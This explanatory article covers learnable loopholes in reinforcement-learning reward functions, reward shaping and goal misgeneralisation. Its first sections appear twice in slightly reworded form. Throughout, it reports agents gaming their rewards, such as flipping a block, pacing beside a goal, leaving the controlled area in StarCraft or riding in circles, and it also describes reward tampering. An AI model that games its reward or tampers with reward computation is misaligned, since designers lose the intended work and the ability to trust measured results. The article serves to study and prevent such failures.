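# Learnable Loopholes in Reward Functions and Their Relation to Reward Shaping

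## Reward functions, returns and what a loophole is

In reinforcement learning, a learnable loophole is behaviour that earns a program more reward while doing its task worse, as judged by the person who set the task. The program learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after each action and gradually changing its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and poker and control the cooling of data centres. In each case, someone first had to choose a rule for assigning rewards, to represent what the program was meant to achieve. Loopholes arise because a rule can fit its purpose well in every case its designer considered, but badly in one that the program finds.

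### The basic terms

The program that acts is the agent, and its situation at a given moment is the state. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. If the agent follows a policy from some starting state until the task ends, the complete run of states and actions is a trajectory. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step of that run, depending on the state, the action and the state that follows. Adding up the rewards gives the return of the trajectory:

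G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each later reward a little further. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues assume this for tasks with a definite end, such as a drive across town, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They also call the return of a trajectory its utility. Even values of γ just below 1 can greatly reduce later rewards. Knox calculates in a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, that for a car making ten decisions a second, γ = 0.99 reduces a reward 23 seconds away to a tenth of its value. With γ = 0.9 the same loss takes about two seconds.

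One policy can produce different trajectories, because the environment involves chance and often the policy does too. So a policy's score is its expected return, the average of G over the trajectories it produces. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

A reward function ranks whole policies as well as marking single steps as good or bad. Together with the discount factor and the starting states, it gives every possible policy a score, and the scores put the policies in order. Knox illustrates this with three ways a drive can go. Arriving has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and crashing has −50. This order looks sensible, but a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above leaving the car parked. The person in Knox's example would rather leave it parked, but the returns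 imply the opposite preference, even though nobody wrote it down.

Learning is a search for a policy at the top of this ranking. Many algorithms roughly repeat two steps: they estimate the current policy's expected return from experience, then change the policy in a way that should raise that estimate. The designer's intention affects these steps only through the reward values. A better algorithm gets closer to the top of the ranking, whether or not the designer intended the policies there.

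### What the term "learnable loophole" means

The term comes from the same paper on driving, in which Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and drew up eight checks that a designer can run on a reward function. The fourth, "Identifying learnable loopholes", applies after training, when a designer sees a pattern of undesirable behaviour in what the agent has learned. If that behaviour raises the return, it is a loophole in the everyday legal sense, a way of breaking the spirit of the law while keeping to its letter. In his lecture, Knox says that the agent raises its return through "behavior that decreases its performance in the eyes of its designer(s)".

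Both halves of the definition must hold. An agent that drives badly because it has not finished learning performs worse, but its return is also lower, so it has not found a loophole. An agent that finds a strange route to a high return, and does the job better as a result, has not found one either.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot-arm experiment that meets both conditions. The designers wanted the arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent according to the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly hard. Flipping it over also raises its bottom face, and the agent learned to do that instead.

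### A corridor worked through

The smallest example I know of in this literature needs only a corridor.

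## Reward functions, returns and what a loophole is

In reinforcement learning, a learnable loophole is behaviour that earns a computer program more reward while doing the job worse, as judged by the person who set it. The program learns by trial and error: it receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and poker and control the cooling of data centres. Each time, someone first had to choose a rule for assigning rewards, as a stand-in for the program's purpose. Loopholes arise because a rule can fit its purpose well in every case its author thought of, but badly in a case that the learner finds.

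### The basic terms

The program that acts is the agent, and its situation at a given moment is the state. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. If the agent follows a policy from some starting state until the task ends, the complete run of states and actions is a trajectory. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step of that run, depending on the state, the action and the state that follows. Adding up the rewards gives the return of the trajectory:

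G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each later reward a little further. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) assumes this for tasks with a definite end, such as a drive across town, and also calls the return of a trajectory its utility. Even a γ just below 1 can shrink later rewards quickly. In a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates that for a car making ten decisions a second, γ = 0.99 leaves a reward 23 seconds away with a tenth of its value. With γ = 0.9 the same loss takes about two seconds.

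One policy can produce different trajectories, because the environment often involves chance and the policy may too. So the score of a policy is its expected return, the average of G over the trajectories it produces. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

A reward function, together with the discount factor and the starting states, gives every possible policy a score and so ranks them all. Knox illustrates this with three ways a drive can go. Arriving has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and crashing has −50. These returns put the outcomes in what looks like a sensible order, but they also rank a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time above staying parked, because its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That preference follows from the returns even though nobody wrote it down, and the person in Knox's example would rather leave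 the car parked.

Learning is a search for the policy at the top of this ranking. Roughly speaking, many algorithms alternate between estimating the current policy's expected return from experience and changing the policy in a way that should raise that estimate. The designer's intention affects these steps only through the rewards. A better algorithm gets closer to the top of the ranking, whether or not the policy there is what the designer intended.

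### What the term means

The phrase "learnable loophole" comes from the same paper on driving. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and drew up eight checks that a designer can run on a reward function. The fourth check, for learnable loopholes, applies after training, when a designer sees a pattern of undesirable behaviour in what the agent has learned. If that behaviour raises the return, it is a loophole in the everyday legal sense, a way of breaking the spirit of the law while keeping to its letter. In his lecture, Knox says the agent raises its return through "behavior that decreases its performance in the eyes of its designer(s)".

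A behaviour is a loophole only if it earns a higher return and does the job worse. An agent that drives badly because it has not finished learning does the job worse, but its return is also lower, so it has not found a loophole. A strange route to a high return is not a loophole either if it leads the agent to do the job better.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot-arm experiment that meets both conditions. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching that block. Picking the red block up and placing it is fairly hard. The agent instead learned to flip it over, which also raises the bottom face.

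### A corridor, worked through

A corridor example, simplified from an exercise in Knox's lecture, is enough to show the mechanism with exact numbers. In the exercise, an agent moves about a grid, and its task is to reach a goal cell in the shortest average time. One candidate reward function gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, and the episode (one run of the task) ends at the goal. Knox asks whether an agent that maximises its expected return would ever finish.

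If the agent starts five cells from the goal, with 100 steps and no discounting, walking straight there earns 5 and ends the episode after five steps. The agent could instead walk four cells, earning 4, and then alternate between a step back, which earns 0, and a step forward, which earns 1. The remaining 96 steps hold 48 such pairs, so the total is 52. No policy can earn more, because the agent can take at most five more steps forward than back, which limits it to 52 forward steps out of 100. An agent able to count its steps could also earn 52 by entering the goal on step 99, 94 steps later than necessary.

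The table gives the return of each behaviour under this reward function and under two others from the lecture.

| Behaviour | +1 towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 0 towards the goal, −1 otherwise | −1 for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal (5 steps) | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Pace beside the goal until time runs out (100 steps) | 52 | −48 | −100 |
| Pace, then enter the goal on step 99 | 52 | −47 | −99 |

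The middle column subtracts 1 from the first column's reward at every step. Knox notes that this leaves the same policies optimal when all trajectories have the same length. In the corridor, however, a policy can lengthen its trajectory by staying away from the goal, so the subtraction changes the best behaviour from pacing to walking. The third column has the further advantage that its return is the negative of the time taken, which is the quantity the designer cared about. The middle column still depends on the designer having judged correctly which steps lead to the goal.

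Discounting weakens the loophole but often does not remove it. An agent in the cell beside the goal earns 1 by entering at once. If it steps away, comes back and then enters, it earns 0, then 1, then 1, which is worth γ + γ² with discounting. The detour is better when γ + γ² is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.618. The same is true of each further detour, so with no step limit the agent does best by never entering. Repeating the detour forever is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 this is about 50, against 1 for finishing the task. Knox reports that algorithms often run with γ around 0.99, well above the threshold.

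### What "learnable" adds

A reward function can misrank policies that no learner will ever reach. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a proxy reward, which is used in training, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. They call the proxy unhackable if raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower it under the true reward. They prove that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this holds only when one of the two functions is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. So nearly every imperfect reward function puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. If each such pair counted as a loophole, almost every reward function ever built would have one, and the term would be of little use to a designer.

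"Learnable" limits the term to behaviour that a learner can reach, which depends on the learner. Pacing in the corridor is very easy to reach, since an agent that moves at random will do some of it in its first few seconds. By contrast, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a type of programming error, in the code of its own reward function. A weak learner would never find that. Krakovna and colleagues point out more generally that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses, so the poorer one stays closer to what the designer meant.

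Even in the corridor, whether the agent exploits the loophole depends on the learning algorithm. Knox separates the problem's discount factor from the one an algorithm uses internally to keep learning stable. If the problem has no discounting but the algorithm uses γ = 0.5, which is below 0.618, the agent walks straight to the goal and the designer sees nothing wrong. The reward function still ranks pacing far above walking, and an agent trained with γ = 0.99 would pace. A clean training run is therefore weaker evidence about the reward function than about the particular learner and its settings.

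### The quarrel with "reward hacking"

Most writers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues object that these terms "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed utility function. The pacing agent in the corridor, for example, has found the best possible solution to the problem it was given.

There is hardly any disagreement on the substance. Krakovna and colleagues, who use "specification gaming" in their title, attribute such behaviour to the misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, explains reward hacking through King Midas, whose wish the genie grants exactly as the king worded it. The objection is to the connotation that the agent cheated. This matters somewhat in practice, because a designer who thinks so may look for the fault in the algorithm when,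 in these cases, it is in the reward function.

The description "correctly optimising a flawed function" does not fit everything that people call reward hacking well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For instance, the video game Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score, even though the rule the designer had in mind may have been good. Learnable loopholes, as Knox and colleagues use the term, belong with reward gaming.

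### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Discussions of loopholes soon run into the phrase "reward shaping", and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In the narrower sense, which Knox and colleagues use, shaping means that the designer keeps the true reward and adds a second one, the shaping reward, to help the agent learn faster. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the formula r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. For example, a football-playing agent might get a small reward for touching the ball, on top of its reward for winning. The shaping reward can change which policy is optimal, although some forms, including potential-based shaping, provably do not.

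In the looser sense, shaping means any change to a reward function, including a change to its objective. "Reward revision" is a clearer name for changing the objective. *ARMS* (2026), on training several agents together, defines shaping as altering the original reward function by either adding a term or replacing the function outright. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes supplemental rewards, but it also calls "reward shaping" the most common name for reward engineering and design methods in general.

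The difference matters because a hint can open a loophole, while a designer closes one by revising the reward. The first preprint of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* contained the sentence "Existence of a loophole implies reward shaping". The sentence meant that a loophole is a sign that shaping, in the sense of hints, is already present. A reader with the looser sense in mind could easily take it as advice to do some shaping, which is nearly the opposite. The claim was also too strong, since a designer can create a loophole by misdescribing an outcome, without adding any hint, as the block-stacking reward shows. The sentence no longer appears in the version published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023).

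The corridor's +1 doesn't fit this vocabulary neatly. It rewards a way of getting to the goal, as a hint would, but there is no separate reward for reaching the goal. Knox remarks that most reinforcement-learning problems in practice also have a single reward function with the shaping already mixed in, so the designer has no written statement of the true objective to compare it with.

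## Why a learned loophole counts against the reward function

When a trained agent misbehaves, the reward function is only one possible cause, and different causes need different remedies. More training may fix an agent that has not finished learning, but an agent that has found a loophole will only get better at exploiting it. Knox and colleagues treat a learned loophole as strong evidence of a problem with the reward function. Checking for one is among four checks whose failure, in their view, identifies such a problem, while failing any of their other four is only a warning. That conclusion depends on first ruling out the other explanations for the misbehavior.

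### Rival explanations

Suppose a simulated car keeps swerving between lanes on an open road. If swerving earns more reward than driving straight, it is a loophole. But driving straight might earn more, and the learner might have failed to learn it because training ended early or settled on a policy that no small change improved. Published results often don't show which explanation is right. Among the driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used reward shaping, and only three of those reported the return their agents achieved. Most judged the agents by other measures. When such a paper reports frequent collisions, a reader cannot tell how much of the fault lies with the algorithm and how much with the reward function.

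A policy can also learn a goal that matched the reward only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of this. In one, using the platform video game CoinRun, the agent earned 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

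The CoinRun reward function was correct throughout, since it gave a reward of 10 for the coin wherever the coin was. In training, moving right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward, so the agent could not tell them apart by their rewards. Raising the reward to 100 would not have helped, because an agent that always moved right would have collected the 100 too. Changing the training levels did help, and agents did much better in the test levels when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

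In other cases the rewards are reasonable but the environment is flawed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, separates flawed reward signals from environments that the designer has not constrained enough. One benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, provided an example of each. In this benchmark, a learning agent controls each unit of a small army in the game StarCraft II. The flawed reward was for damaging the health or shields of enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back. The agents learned to spare those enemies until their shields recovered, then damage them again.

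In early runs without such intermediate rewards, the agents learned to leave the area where the software let them control their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought fairly well. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was working until they looked at the agents' behaviour. They had wanted the agents to learn to fight, so they removed the loophole by changing what happened at the boundary.

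Sometimes the behaviour is good and the designer's expectation was wrong. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which broke a convention about how far from the edge of the board such a stone belongs. Some players thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game, and nobody would call it a loophole.

### The minimal-change test

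A designer who suspects a loophole can simply think about whether the rewards encourage the behaviour. Knox and colleagues propose something more rigorous, which takes three steps:

1. Take a trajectory in which the undesirable behaviour occurs, and estimate its return.
2. Change that trajectory as little as possible so that the behaviour no longer occurs, and estimate the return again.
3. Compare the two. If the trajectory with the undesirable behaviour has the higher return, a loophole likely exists.

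The change needs to be small so that the two drives differ only in the swerving. The gap between their returns then measures how much the reward function rewards or penalizes swerving, rather than the effect of some other difference.

A highway-driving reward function that Min and colleagues published in 2019 illustrates the arithmetic. Knox and colleagues list its four terms in their appendix. At every step the car earns (v − 40)/40, where v is its speed in km/h and must lie between 40 and 80, so this term ranges from 0 to 1. The car also earns 0.5 for each overtake, loses 0.25 for each lane change and loses 10 for a collision. The overtaking bonus seems to encourage passing the same car repeatedly. The appendix does not report that any agent did this, so what follows is only an illustration.

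Say the agent has just passed a slower car in the next lane. It eases off until it is behind, then speeds up and passes again for another 0.5. The amended trajectory leaves this out and continues at 80 km/h. If both drives have the same number of steps, the second overtake changes the return by

0.5 − (speed lost, summed over the steps)/40.

The manoeuvre yields a net gain if the lost speed adds up to less than 20 km/h. One step at 65 km/h instead of 80 reduces the reward by 15/40 = 0.375, so the manoeuvre gains 0.125. Two such steps reduce it by 0.75, which results in a net loss. An extra lane change lowers the 20 km/h threshold to 10 km/h, and two extra lane changes cancel the whole bonus.

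The assumption about equal steps fails here. Min and colleagues end each episode when the car has covered a fixed distance, so a slower car gets more steps and earns reward on those too. Because the distance is fixed, the speeds at all the steps add up to the same total however the car drives. Without discounting, the speed term therefore sums to a constant minus the number of steps, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 per step. An extra overtake is then worth half a step of delay, and the limit on lost speed becomes 40 km/h rather than 20.

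Whether the trick increases the agent's total reward depends on how long a step lasts in simulated time. The first author did not know, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps a second, a common setting for the software. Suppose the other car is travelling at 60 km/h and the agent must drop back five metres. At 40 km/h, the lowest speed allowed, this takes 0.9 seconds and leaves the agent 10 metres short of where it would have been at 80 km/h. It finishes 0.45 seconds, or 13.5 steps, later. The agent therefore loses 13.5 in reward for a bonus of 0.5, so the rewards heavily discourage the trick. If a step lasts two seconds, as in another of the reviewed papers, the agent can drop back five and a half metres in a single step at 50 km/h. It then loses 0.375 for the same bonus, so the trick increases its total reward.

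So the same four terms contain this loophole at only one of the two step lengths. Someone who read only the reward function would probably have guessed wrong about the faster setting.

### What each result implies

The comparison divides the five explanations into two groups, and the designer needs one more piece of information to choose within a group.

| Explanation | Trajectory with the higher return | What else the designer would see | Where the repair belongs |
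|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards favour the behaviour | Observed | The designer still thinks the amended trajectory better, and the environment works as intended | Reward function |
| The environment has a fault | Observed | The advantage disappears once the fault is gone | Usually the environment |
| The designer's expectation was wrong | Observed | On reflection, the designer thinks the observed trajectory better | None needed |
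| The learner stopped short | Amended | The agent also earns less than it could in training situations | Algorithm or length of training |
| The policy learned the wrong goal | Amended | The agent does well in training situations and skilfully does something else in new ones | Training situations |

In CoinRun, running past the coin earns 0 and the same run with a detour to the coin earns 10, so the reward function is not to blame. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a better test, because the behaviour looks so much like a loophole. An agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, as if collecting keys were rewarded. The extra keys earned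 nothing, and with discounting the delay would have lowered the return. The amended trajectory, which goes to the chests sooner, therefore earns more.

When the amended trajectory scores higher, the designer still has to determine whether the policy learned the wrong goal or is incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by scoring the policy a second time, on the goal it seems to have learned. In one task, a mouse should find cheese but may have learned to head for a corner, so the second score gives +1 the first time the mouse reaches the corner. A mouse that fails to get the cheese but scores well on corners is competent but has learned the wrong goal, while one that scores badly on both is incompetent.

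Both returns should use the problem's own discount factor. If the observed trajectory has the higher return only under the stronger discounting that the algorithm uses internally, the fault is in the algorithm's settings.

Among the explanations in which the observed trajectory has the higher return, a faulty environment is the hardest to distinguish from a faulty reward. Sometimes the designer can check by running the same policy in a more accurate environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent got a high score by moving in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. This doesn't work in the real game, and the researchers warned that such policies fail there. A high return in the imitation and a low return in the real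 game suggest that the imitation is faulty.

Often there is no original to go back to, and whether the flaw lies in the reward or the environment then depends partly on how the designer repairs the task. Dharna and colleagues call this distinction fuzzy, because reward and environment specify the task jointly. They class the StarCraft agents that walked out of bounds as an environmental weakness, because the researchers responded by changing the boundary. If the researchers had instead added a penalty for losing control of the units, they say, the same behaviour would have been classed as a flawed reward. In an early version of a hide-and-seek game, where the playing area had no edge, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. The researchers repaired this both ways, adding walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it. Krakovna and colleagues go further and count simulator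 bugs as errors in the task specification, because the designer assumed something false about the simulator's physics.

A designer can accept this and still use the test. If the worse trajectory gets a higher return, the reward function and the environment together rank the two trajectories wrongly. Blaming the reward function alone also requires judging that the environment is as it should be. That judgement is easy to make for a car on a real road, because nobody can change the road's physics.

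Telling a loophole from a welcome surprise depends on human judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and AlphaGo's move on one spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish such solutions. Go is an easy case because winning is the whole purpose, and the reward measured winning. Dharna and colleagues describe a harder case. Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, tended to play Germany as a naval power, which left the country's western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thinks that experienced players, himself included, could improve their average results by copying it, but he won't, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Diplodocus found a good strategy if the purpose is good average results, but its objective was incomplete if steady results matter too.

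### Why the verdict is only "likely"

Knox and colleagues say that a loophole "likely" exists when the worse trajectory earns more. The hedge is needed partly because a single run can be lucky. The learner is trained to raise its average return over many runs, but the test as described uses only one. For example, a car might overtake before a blind bend. This usually earns 1 more than staying in lane, but one time in twenty the car crashes and earns 50 less. A designer who examines a run without a crash may conclude that the rewards favour overtaking. On average, though, overtaking lowers the return by 1.55 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55), so the car may have overtaken because it was still experimenting or had learned badly.

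Bad luck can also make a policy look worse than it is. In Knox's example of the three drives, a run that ends in a crash looks much worse than staying parked, but the policy that produced it can still rank above staying parked. Knox therefore defines an aligned reward function as one that orders probability distributions over outcomes, not just single outcomes, as the person would. Comparing the average return over many runs from the same situation, with and without the behaviour, reduces the effect of luck.

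The other reason is that the amended trajectory may be impossible for any policy to produce. For example, a car may brake before every crossing where a building blocks the view. If nothing was coming in the recorded run, editing out the braking raises the return, which wrongly suggests that the learner failed to find a better behaviour. The car could not have known that the road was clear, and a policy that never braked would sometimes hit something. An impossible alternative can also lead us to blame the reward function wrongly. If a robot scrapes a door frame because it is too wide for the door, a slower trajectory without the scrape may earn less than the observed one, though the designer would surely prefer it. The reward function does rank these two trajectories in the wrong order, but this has no effect on what the robot does, because no learner could have avoided the scrape.

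Changing one action also changes what happens afterwards, because other drivers react and the car reaches the next junction at a different time. A designer working on paper has to guess these later effects, but one with a simulator can make the change and rerun the rest of the drive.

Knox and colleagues have a related check that avoids some of this difficulty. It compares a trajectory the agent can achieve with certainty, often by doing nothing, with a risk that leads to either a better trajectory or a worse one. For a car, the certain option is to stay parked. The designer calculates how likely the better outcome must be for the reward function to rank the risk higher, then asks whether people would accept those odds.

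### Crashing against staying parked

The minimal-change test is one way to find two trajectories to compare, but a designer can also make up the pair without observing any behaviour. Knox and colleagues did this for driving. In one trajectory the drive goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other the car stays parked. They presumed that any suitable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a guaranteed crash. They could compare the returns for nine of the ten reward functions they examined in most detail, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

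| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with the overtaking bonus | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The figures are undiscounted estimates by Knox and colleagues, who had to assume the speed and route length for some tasks. They expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the orderings. The CARLA row shows how the ordering arises. The car earns 1 per metre, so driving half of a one-kilometre route earns 500. It gets 3 more for having reached 60 km/h. Ending up wholly outside its lane subtracts 2, and wrecking the car completely subtracts 0.00002.

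In each of the first three rows, the crash earns about half as much as the whole drive, much as if the car had stopped early. Six of the seven failures involve ordinary driving. The other comes from a racing video game, to which Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply.

The last row belongs to one of the two reward functions that passed. It ranks the individual trajectories correctly but still gives a dangerous driver a higher expected return than a parked car. With those three returns, a policy that crosses safely 84% of the time and crashes the other 16% has an expected return of about −0.94, compared with −1 for staying parked.

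### What one reversed pair proves

Knox and colleagues require that trajectory A be less preferred than trajectory B if and only if A has the lower return. This requirement has no exceptions, so one pair that violates it shows that the reward function does not rank trajectories as the designer does, even if it orders every other pair correctly.

The size of the gap between the returns does not show how much harm the error does. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the gap ten times as large but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues note that a pair does imply that the error is severe when people strongly prefer one of the two trajectories, as they do when the other ends in a crash. Beyond that, the harm depends on whether the pair influences what the agent ends up doing.

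Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house in which the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the reward function gives 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen (2 versus 1), although it is truly worth less (2.5 versus 3). The error does no harm if the robot has time for the whole house, because it will clean all three rooms under either set of values. But if it has time only for the kitchen or for the attic and bedroom, it will clean the attic and bedroom, and the owner will lose 0.5 out of a possible 3.

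The driving results follow the same pattern. All seven reward functions that rank crashing above staying parked rank completing the drive above both, so a car able to drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The incorrect ranking causes problems when the car cannot drive well and should stay parked. Knox and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that the seven rankings are wrong, but it doesn't show that any agent learned to crash because of them.

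### Possible loopholes and learned ones

How common are reversed pairs? Skalse and colleagues answer this with a definition and a theorem. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

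That is, moving from π to π′ is an improvement by the first measure and a loss by the second. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. By the theorem mentioned earlier, two reward functions are unhackable over all policies, including random ones, only if one function is constant or both order the policies identically. The paper's abstract gives only the constant case.

Randomness lets an agent mix policies in any proportion, which makes it hard for two different reward functions to rank all policies the same way. Suppose two reward functions agree on the best policy and on the worst, and scale both so that these score 100 and 0. Now take another policy that scores 60 under the first function and 40 under the second. An agent could instead toss a fair coin at the start and follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, for an average of 50 under both functions.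 The first function ranks the other policy above this mixture, 60 to 50, and the second ranks it below, 40 to 50, so the pair is reversed. Whenever a policy's two scores differ, a coin weighted to give an average between them produces a reversed pair. The two functions can therefore rank all policies the same way only if, after scaling, they give every policy the same score.

A policy that tosses a coin once and sticks to the result needs memory, but Skalse and colleagues also prove the theorem for policies without memory, using a geometric argument. The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, so a designer cannot avoid the result by assuming that the learner will score well on the proxy.

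For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem. Each policy has a list of visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The theorem requires that these lists, treated as points, do not all lie on one straight line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one direction along the line, rank them in the opposite direction or rank them all equally, which leaves no such partner.

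The first theorem applies to good reward functions as well as bad ones, so the mere possibility of a loophole gives a designer almost no evidence that a reward function is bad. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise calls the definition canonical but particularly strict. It is strict partly because it counts reversals in both directions equally. A dishwashing robot's reward function gives a low score to solving climate change, which is a reversed pair of sorts, but no robot will come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

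Experiments are consistent with this. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2022) deliberately built imperfect reward functions for nine settings and trained agents on them, and that hacking occurred in five. The theorem implies that the other four reward functions almost certainly had reversed pairs too, but the agents trained on them did not end up exploiting those pairs.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should weight reversed pairs by how likely a learner is to encounter them, and perhaps disregard those that lose very little true reward. That probability is hard to calculate in advance, but a learned loophole supplies some of the missing information because a learner has already reached it. The definition can then be applied to just two policies, the one the agent learned and the same policy with the bad behaviour removed. *Repairing Reward Functions with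 Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* similarly applies it to a set containing only a reference policy and the best policy under the current proxy. If the learned policy has the higher expected return but the designer prefers the corrected one, the designer knows that the reward function ranks this pair wrongly and that ordinary training leads to the worse policy.

The theorem still applies after the designer corrects that part of the reward function. The new version will almost certainly rank some other pair of policies wrongly, and the designer will have to train again to learn whether an agent finds that error.

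## How rewards meant as hints create loopholes

In many of the catastrophic loopholes in the research literature, the agent travels in loops, collecting the same reward on every lap and never finishing the task. Knox and colleagues remark on how often this happens. In the cases below, the repeated reward is a hint, meaning it is given for behaviour that normally leads to success.

### Why designers add hints

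An agent may never find a reward that arrives only at the end of a task. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, with four actions to choose from each time. An agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (1 in 4¹⁰). Until its first success, every attempt earns the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. With a small reward for each correct action, it needs about four tries to find each one, or about forty in all.

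Even when a late reward or punishment arrives, the agent has to work out which of its actions led to it. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that turns the handlebars slightly back and forth, then is punished because the bicycle has fallen over. The agent can't easily tell which turns caused the fall and which helped prevent it. Driving has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, minutes or hours after it sets off.

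Hints can solve both problems. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits reward shaping with much success on tasks where rewards are rare, including state-of-the-art results in the complex video game Dota 2.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle, and then to balance it while riding to a goal. The agent needed no hints to learn to balance. According to Randløv, it received only a punishment when the bicycle fell over, and on average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Early falls came soon after the mistakes that caused them, since the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres.

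A distant goal provides no such quick feedback. According to later papers, the agent earned reward for moving towards the goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting reward without ever arriving. A set of study notes titled *reward shaping* (2021) adds that the agent received no penalty for riding away, which explains the circling.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal and 0 for every metre it moves away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 10 metres somewhere short of the goal, each lap takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away, so it earns 20 for about 63 metres of riding. Riding straight to a goal 500 metres away earns 500, but only once. The circling agent passes that total on its 26th lap and can keep earning more.

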